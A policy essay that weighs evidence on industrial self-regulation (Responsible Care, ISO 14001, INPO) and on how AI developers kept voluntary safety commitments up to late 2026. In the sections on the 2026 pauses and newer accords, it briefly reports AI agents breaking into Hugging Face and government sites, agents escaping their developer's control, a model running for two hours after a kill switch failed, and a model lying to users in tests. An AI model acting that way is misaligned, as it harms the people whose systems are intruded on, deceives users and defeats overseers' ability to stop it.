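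Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with a similar plant outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals more than three years of that decline.

The result depends on the assumption that one plant's improvements don't spread to others under the same owner, which may not hold if engineers share a new method. The size of the effect also varies. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger that covered fewer plants, found no average reduction in pollution relative to the number of employees, and an increase of 7–9% in only some of its models. It is therefore safer to conclude that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution than that it raised pollution by a particular amount.

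The results for accidents were different. Using similar data, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they matched similar plants instead of using an instrumental variable, the estimate fell to 0.66. Even that smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

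The two estimates differ widely, but both show an improvement. A likely explanation is that an explosion injures the company's own workers, stops production and attracts reporters, while routine emissions mostly harm people elsewhere. Companies already had a reason to prevent explosions and may have needed only better methods, which the programme could provide. If so, a voluntary AI standard would do more to keep a developer from losing its own data than to keep its models from harming strangers.

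### Outside certification without a measurable effect

In 2002 the association's representative Terry Yosie answered its early critics by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification of its management system. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme "achieve its promise".

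Later studies don't support that optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. It followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison across 1,136 facilities owned by 566 companies and found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

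Certification may have had some effect that these results don't show, since accidents are rare and even a large sample can miss a modest improvement. But the certifiers examined whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, and the standard set no common limit on emissions, so a company could pass with modest goals. Each company also hired its own auditor, an arrangement that had led to widespread false readings in Gujarat.

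### ISO 14001: better compliance with the law

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, certifies a company's management system but sets no limit on pollution. Any company can apply, including one with a poor environmental record. It has to review its environmental practices, adopt a plan, assign responsibilities and prepare to correct problems. Most certified companies hire an outside auditor, who returns every year. The initial cost is usually $25,000 to $100,000 per facility. The only real penalty for falling short is losing the certificate.

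Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, nevertheless found a benefit. They studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which held the certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that the government listed each facility as violating clean-air rules. The average was 11.4%, or nearly three months out of 24.

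After correcting for which facilities chose to join, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced this share by 7.7 percentage points, or a little under two months over the two years. The estimate is imprecise because only 151 facilities were certified, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from one week to three and a half months.

To separate the standard's effect from differences between the facilities that joined and those that didn't, Potoski and Prakash first modelled the decision to join, using earlier inspections, violations, size, location and emissions. They assumed that past emissions affected later compliance only by making a facility more or less likely to join, because clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping rather than limit the quantity of pollution. That assumption could fail if heavy polluters also attract stricter inspectors.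 They report that their results held without it, although they then had to rely more heavily on the statistical form of the model.

Inspectors' attitudes create another uncertainty. A Wisconsin official called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" among such programmes, but said few regulators would give certified facilities an automatic pass. If inspectors trusted certified facilities even slightly more, those facilities' records would improve without any change in their behaviour.

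This study and the research on Responsible Care's certificates measured different results, so their findings can differ without contradicting each other. In this study, a facility counted as violating the law if it broke the procedural terms of its permit, so better record-keeping could improve its score without reducing its emissions. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the management system helps companies that don't know what the law requires, while the outside audits restrain those that would knowingly break it. Their data can't show how much each contributed. Both explanations depend on existing legal requirements, so an equivalent certificate would help enforce much less in a country where frontier developers have few legal duties.

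### Self-regulation under legal pressure

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when companies keep their promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had used the EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Using the policy signalled that a facility would monitor itself, and Short and Toffel checked whether it later did.

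Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

Penalties may still be useful despite the finding about threats, because all these facilities could face them under the Clean Air Act. A company that volunteers under a specific threat may simply want the threat to go away. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* summarises the research as showing that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter more than their "shaking fists". It also quotes Short's suggestion that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs".

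Inspections weren't randomly assigned, so heavily inspected facilities may have differed in other ways. But the pattern fits the deterrence calculation, in which a large penalty has little effect if nobody checks for violations. It also suggests that companies may lose interest in AI standards they adopted under political pressure once that pressure fades. The White House reportedly applied such pressure when it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to organise themselves or face regulation. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is a useful addition to traditional enforcement but can't replace it.

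### INPO: peer inspection with a regulator behind it

People who believe an industry can police itself often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees describes its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could shut down all their reactors.

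Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced engineers from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch operators at work, question managers and compare what they see with INPO's standards. They discuss their findings with the utility's chief executive and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO shows the ratings to the chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant has a bad rating faces colleagues who know that an accident there could ruin their businesses too. A bad rating also costs his utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Since the utilities own the insurer, they all help pay for one member's accident.

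The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its power to close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the NRC. The NRC then inspected the plant, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Peer pressure can still take a long time to work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years and probably understood its faults earlier and in more detail than the public did, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix them. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's top executives left only after the closure, soon after INPO told the board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate.

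Many observers consider INPO a success. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The United States has not had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island. In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that the oil industry create a similar institute.

The trend is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. A period without a disaster is also weak evidence when disasters are rare. If a serious accident would have happened once every 20 years on average without INPO, there would still have been a 37% chance of getting through any 20-year period without one. And because every utility joined, researchers have no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger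 write in their working paper that this problem affects most self-regulation in concentrated industries.

INPO doesn't publish its ratings or its reports on individual plants, so outsiders can't check whether a low rating predicts trouble or leads to improvement. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports on safety-related events from a public-interest group. INPO had given the NRC those reports on condition that it keep them private.

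INPO has a reasonable argument for secrecy. Plant workers may speak more openly if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and utilities may accept harsher ratings in private. But secrecy also hides INPO's mistakes. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had, over years, eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC investigated its own failure and published the results, while INPO's evaluations of the plant remained confidential. INPO could release ratings after, say, ten years, when they would embarrass few people but still let researchers compare them with later events.

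### How far these cases resemble frontier AI

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO, but it has neither of the two that probably mattered most, weak competition and a strong regulator.

| | Responsible Care | ISO 14001 | INPO | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 180 by 2000 | Open to any company | About 50 utilities at first | Five or six leading developers |
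| Competition | Strong | Depends on the industry | Weak | Very strong |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Weak | Very strong | Growing since the 2026 break-ins |
| Can outsiders see failures? | Emissions and large accidents | Violations of the law | Accidents and NRC findings; not INPO's ratings | Mostly what developers and victims disclose |
| Regulator in reserve | The EPA and state agencies | The same | The NRC, which can close plants | No agency with a statutory power to block releases |

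The small number of developers is an advantage. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that cooperation is easier in a small group, because one or two members may care enough about the result to contribute more than their share. A standards body could gather all the chief executives in one room and show them how each company had performed.

Developers share a reputation to some extent, since the break-ins led to proposed rules for all of them. But a developer can profit from a competitor's accident if customers move to its model. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could share the details of a faulty valve without helping a rival. An AI developer that shares a method for making agents more reliable may give away something it could sell.

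Detecting poor compliance is a bigger problem. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was weak because American law required factories, members or not, to report their emissions every year. They warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent public inventory of dangerous behaviour, and some victims of the 2026 break-ins did not notice them. A developer could skip a test and sell the model for years without any visible accident, while others carried most of the risk, as they do with factory emissions.

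The lack of a regulator that can step in weakens every other sanction. Utilities took INPO's ratings seriously partly because the NRC could act on the same facts. King and Lenox conclude that industry programmes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a government agency or independent certifier that can investigate each company. In the EU, the Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model, so European companies and foreign companies selling there face a regulator more like the NRC. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no government oversight, so it looks more like early Responsible Care than INPO.

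Developers could copy INPO's insurance arrangement without waiting for a law. Suppose six companies agreed to split equally the first $1 billion of damage caused by any one of their models. A careless member's accident could then cost each of the other five about $167 million, so they would have a reason to inspect that member and demand higher payments from it after a bad inspection. The arrangement would need outside supervision, because inspectors from rival companies could misuse trade secrets or invent faults to delay a competitor.

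If all the leading developers join a new body on the same day, researchers will have no non-members to compare them with, as with INPO. The body could avoid part of this problem by phasing in its requirements. For example, it could record incidents and skipped tests at every company for six months, then draw lots to decide which companies begin surprise checks in January and which begin in July. The baseline has to come first because nobody can reconstruct it reliably once the checks have begun. With so few companies, the comparison would be rough, but measuring each company's releases and test runs separately would help.

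## How AI companies have kept the commitments they signed

AI companies have been signing voluntary safety commitments since 2023, and none of these carry a penalty for breaking them. The companies have mostly kept the promises that require little of them or help sell a product. Their record is worse on letting outsiders look for flaws and on stopping work that becomes too dangerous. It is hard to be more exact because nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

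### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change.

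The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company had no obligations for a new model that only matched its rivals'. The September version compared each new model with the company's own best one, which mostly fixed this problem for the companies that signed later.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the commitments. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed in about 76% of the 480 cases. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording, since people can reasonably differ about what it takes to "protect children".

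OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the others. This gap doesn't show that the Forum improved its members' behaviour. Its members include the largest developers, which have more staff to write reports, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories already worked more or less as they had promised.

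The companies did best on labelling, with an average of 92%. Many got full marks automatically because they made no audio or image models, but the eight that did still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment. Labelling was also the subject on which the industry had a detailed technical standard, C2PA's, so companies that wanted to comply knew what to build. Six of the eight sat on C2PA's steering committee.

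Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results, only because they give Palantir zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. On either count, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that qualified. The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every danger on the White House's list, but every company had described what its models could do, which also helps market them.

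A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have done the work without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. Companies also have a good reason to keep security details private, because a full account of how they guard their model weights would help a thief. Some scores may also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation.

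The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within about six months listing what they did for each promise and what they changed because of it. Someone outside the company would need to check the report. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, but did not say whether it covered the company's AI systems.

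### Publishing a safety framework after the Seoul summit

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anyone can check whether a company kept this promise. Four more companies signed later.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one or published one around the time of the Seoul summit. Several others, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, waited until the deadline. xAI met it with a draft and said it would finish within three months, but took until August. Nvidia published after the summit. The remaining four were Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

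Six signatories had published no framework when METR compiled its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Mistral also signed the EU's code, which may require it to submit a framework privately to the AI Office, but it had promised at Seoul to publish one.

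The signatories' strictest promise was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of a UK government press release, if they could not keep the risks below their own thresholds. A company could still meet the deadline with a framework that left this promise out, in part or in full. In METR's comparison, nine of the 12 companies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six included both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere included neither.

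*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks in more detail. It found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices their peers already use, though they would still fall well short of full marks.

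### The AI Safety Index

Some evaluators look at a company's overall conduct instead of a single list of promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, publishes the best-known example, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), about twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

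The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew about, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area scores.

| Company | Grade and score | Answered the survey | Seoul commitments |
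|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Framework published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Framework published |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Framework published |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | Signed, no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | Did not sign |
| xAI | F (0.65) | No | Framework published |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | Did not sign |
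| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | Signed, no framework |

The index gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage and a C in its results table. The C is correct, because OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+ on the institute's scale. Small differences in score mean little. Z.ai and Alibaba are only 0.01 points apart, and readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

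Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises developers that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer can hardly do once it has released the weights. But an open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework, as Meta did while it was releasing the weights of its Llama models.

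Axios also pointed out that several of the experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are known for worrying about advanced AI. The choice of indicators reflects similar views. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could be careful and open and still reject that ban. The grades are best read as the opinion of experts who are worried about advanced AI and have looked closely at the public record.

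### What happens when a score depends on disclosure

The five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest scores. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's grade, and the index offers no way to separate the two explanations. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

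xAI's rating on the Seoul commitments shows the difficulty. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", on the basis of the company's own survey response. In 2026 xAI did not answer, and the rating fell to "in progress". The company may have become less careful, or it may have stopped filling in a form.

Disclosing a weakness can also hurt a company. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said outsiders had finished some tests only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute criticised it for this. Companies that said nothing avoided that criticism, although some of them may do worse. If scores affect sales or regulation, companies will learn to publish more about what they do well and keep quiet about the rest.

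An embedded evaluator or an auditor with access to records could find out what a company doesn't disclose. Until such people can publish their findings, scores like these are most reliable for promises to publish something. Outsiders can confirm that Mistral has published no safety framework, for example, but they can't tell how well a company protects its model weights.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

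Companies can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It said the developer that stopped would also lose its ability to study the newest models. It added that a single company could not achieve some of the protections in its old policy, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Anthropic kept some duties, such as regular risk reports, and presented others as recommendations for the whole industry.

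The first of these arguments is the strongest, but the exception is likely to apply exactly when a pause would matter. Suppose three developers have equally powerful models, and each finds that its model could help someone make a pathogen and that its safeguards don't work. If all three have a policy like Anthropic's, none has to stop, because none has a significant lead, even though each might have agreed to stop if the others did too. Each company also judges for itself whether it is ahead.

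Critics were more concerned about the effect on other companies' promises. One of the institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. METR had listed these three and Anthropic among six companies whose frameworks included conditions for halting both development and deployment. On the Future of Life Institute's summary page, Russell accuses companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His charge goes further than the policies' wording. OpenAI's competitor clause, for example, still commits the company to remain more protective than its rival.

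The Seoul promise, as the British government described it, makes no exception for what competitors do. A developer that could not keep a risk below its threshold and carried on because a rival had would break the promise. But each developer sets its own threshold, so it could avoid breaking the promise by raising the threshold first.

All 12 frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, which a fast-moving field needs. Anthropic issued four versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five more since February 2026. Anthropic describes how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the scaling policy is probably still a promise that the company can rewrite when it wants to.

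### The pauses of 2026

Yet in the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work without waiting for competitors. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in its framework, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, it announced that it had also stopped part of its training for two weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after more incidents, OpenAI said it would pause training and other work in which its most capable models used tools.

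On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users in internal tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Fladgate reports. Fladgate calls this a rare case of a developer halting a release over safety.

No common standard explains these decisions, because none set a limit that the models had exceeded. OpenAI set the "bar" itself, and its internal policy better explains the decisions, at least for the work on GPT-6 Astra. The company's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, and OpenAI began restricting work when it could no longer rule that level out.

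Public pressure is harder to separate from the accidents that caused it. The August pauses came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when journalists, customers and legislators were asking questions. Any company would want to repair its systems after such an event, even if nobody had heard about it. A model that lies to its users is also hard to sell. The White House meeting on 29 September can't have caused the cancellation, since Fladgate describes the meeting as a response to it. But OpenAI was already under pressure over break-ins at Australian and American government sites.

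The most likely explanation is that the accidents made the danger obvious and staff knew from their companies' internal rules what to do about it. To test this, outsiders would need to know how often models had failed internal tests in periods without such accidents, and how the companies had responded. If OpenAI had released models with similar test results in 2025, the headlines probably mattered more than the rules.

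These pauses were also much smaller than the ones the old pledges described. Each company temporarily stopped some of its own work or cancelled an update, and kept selling its other models. The Future of Life Institute reports that by June both companies had endorsed the option of a general pause, but only if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

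In September, Anthropic declined to give the British government's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to Fladgate, this was the first time that had happened with a major model. Testing by the institute is voluntary, so Anthropic could refuse without breaking a rule.

### Which of the newest promises a company could break

Companies or their advisers produced three more texts in the last months of 2026. The deadlines that the White House Accord's signatories agreed to in December are the strongest part of the three, because they are specific enough that an outsider could show a company had missed one.

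| Text | Most specific clause | What would clearly break it | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Include AI systems in existing rewards for reporting flaws | Leaving AI systems out | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework before the summit in France | No framework by February 2025 | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Have an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | No auditor by that date | None |
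| Paris call, 2026 | Permit some independent testing | Refusing all independent testers | None reported |
| Buckingham Palace principles, 2026 | Keep humans in control at all times | Nothing that everyone would agree on | None reported |

Under the Accord, a company without an outside auditor on 1 January 2027 will have missed a public deadline. But a company could meet that deadline by hiring a lenient auditor for a narrow task, and could meet the 31 January deadline for minimum standards for internal controls by adopting weak ones. Missing either date carries no penalty, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the American ban on deceptive business practices, could bring a case against a company that falsely told customers it had complied.

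Six governments signed the Paris call in November: Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, disclose their models' capabilities and risks, and shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit says it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce these commitments.

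The word "some" makes the testing clause easy to keep. Anthropic could withhold every model from the AI Security Institute and still comply by inviting a different tester. The promise to follow common technical standards has no content until somebody writes those standards. The promise to shut down a faulty system is more useful, but it needs a time limit. In an incident on 20 September that Fladgate describes, an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. A company could claim to have kept the promise because it did shut the model down, even if critics thought two hours was far too long. A clause that required the company to stop a model within ten minutes and test the switch every month would make it clear whether the company had complied.

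The vaguest of the three texts came out at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together American and European leaders, published ten principles that grew out of a meeting King Charles had held with AI executives in Scotland in September. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV quotes the principle that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and describes another, that humans must always remain in control.

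OpenAI had lost control of its own agents in July, before the second principle was published, so a strict reader could say the company was already in breach of it. The company could answer that people regained control and that the principle describes an aim. The principle doesn't define control, so neither could prove the other wrong. The Associated Press reported no penalty or method of checking compliance, and attending the event did not commit a company to anything. The principles could still influence a stronger text. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that week that he wanted world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.
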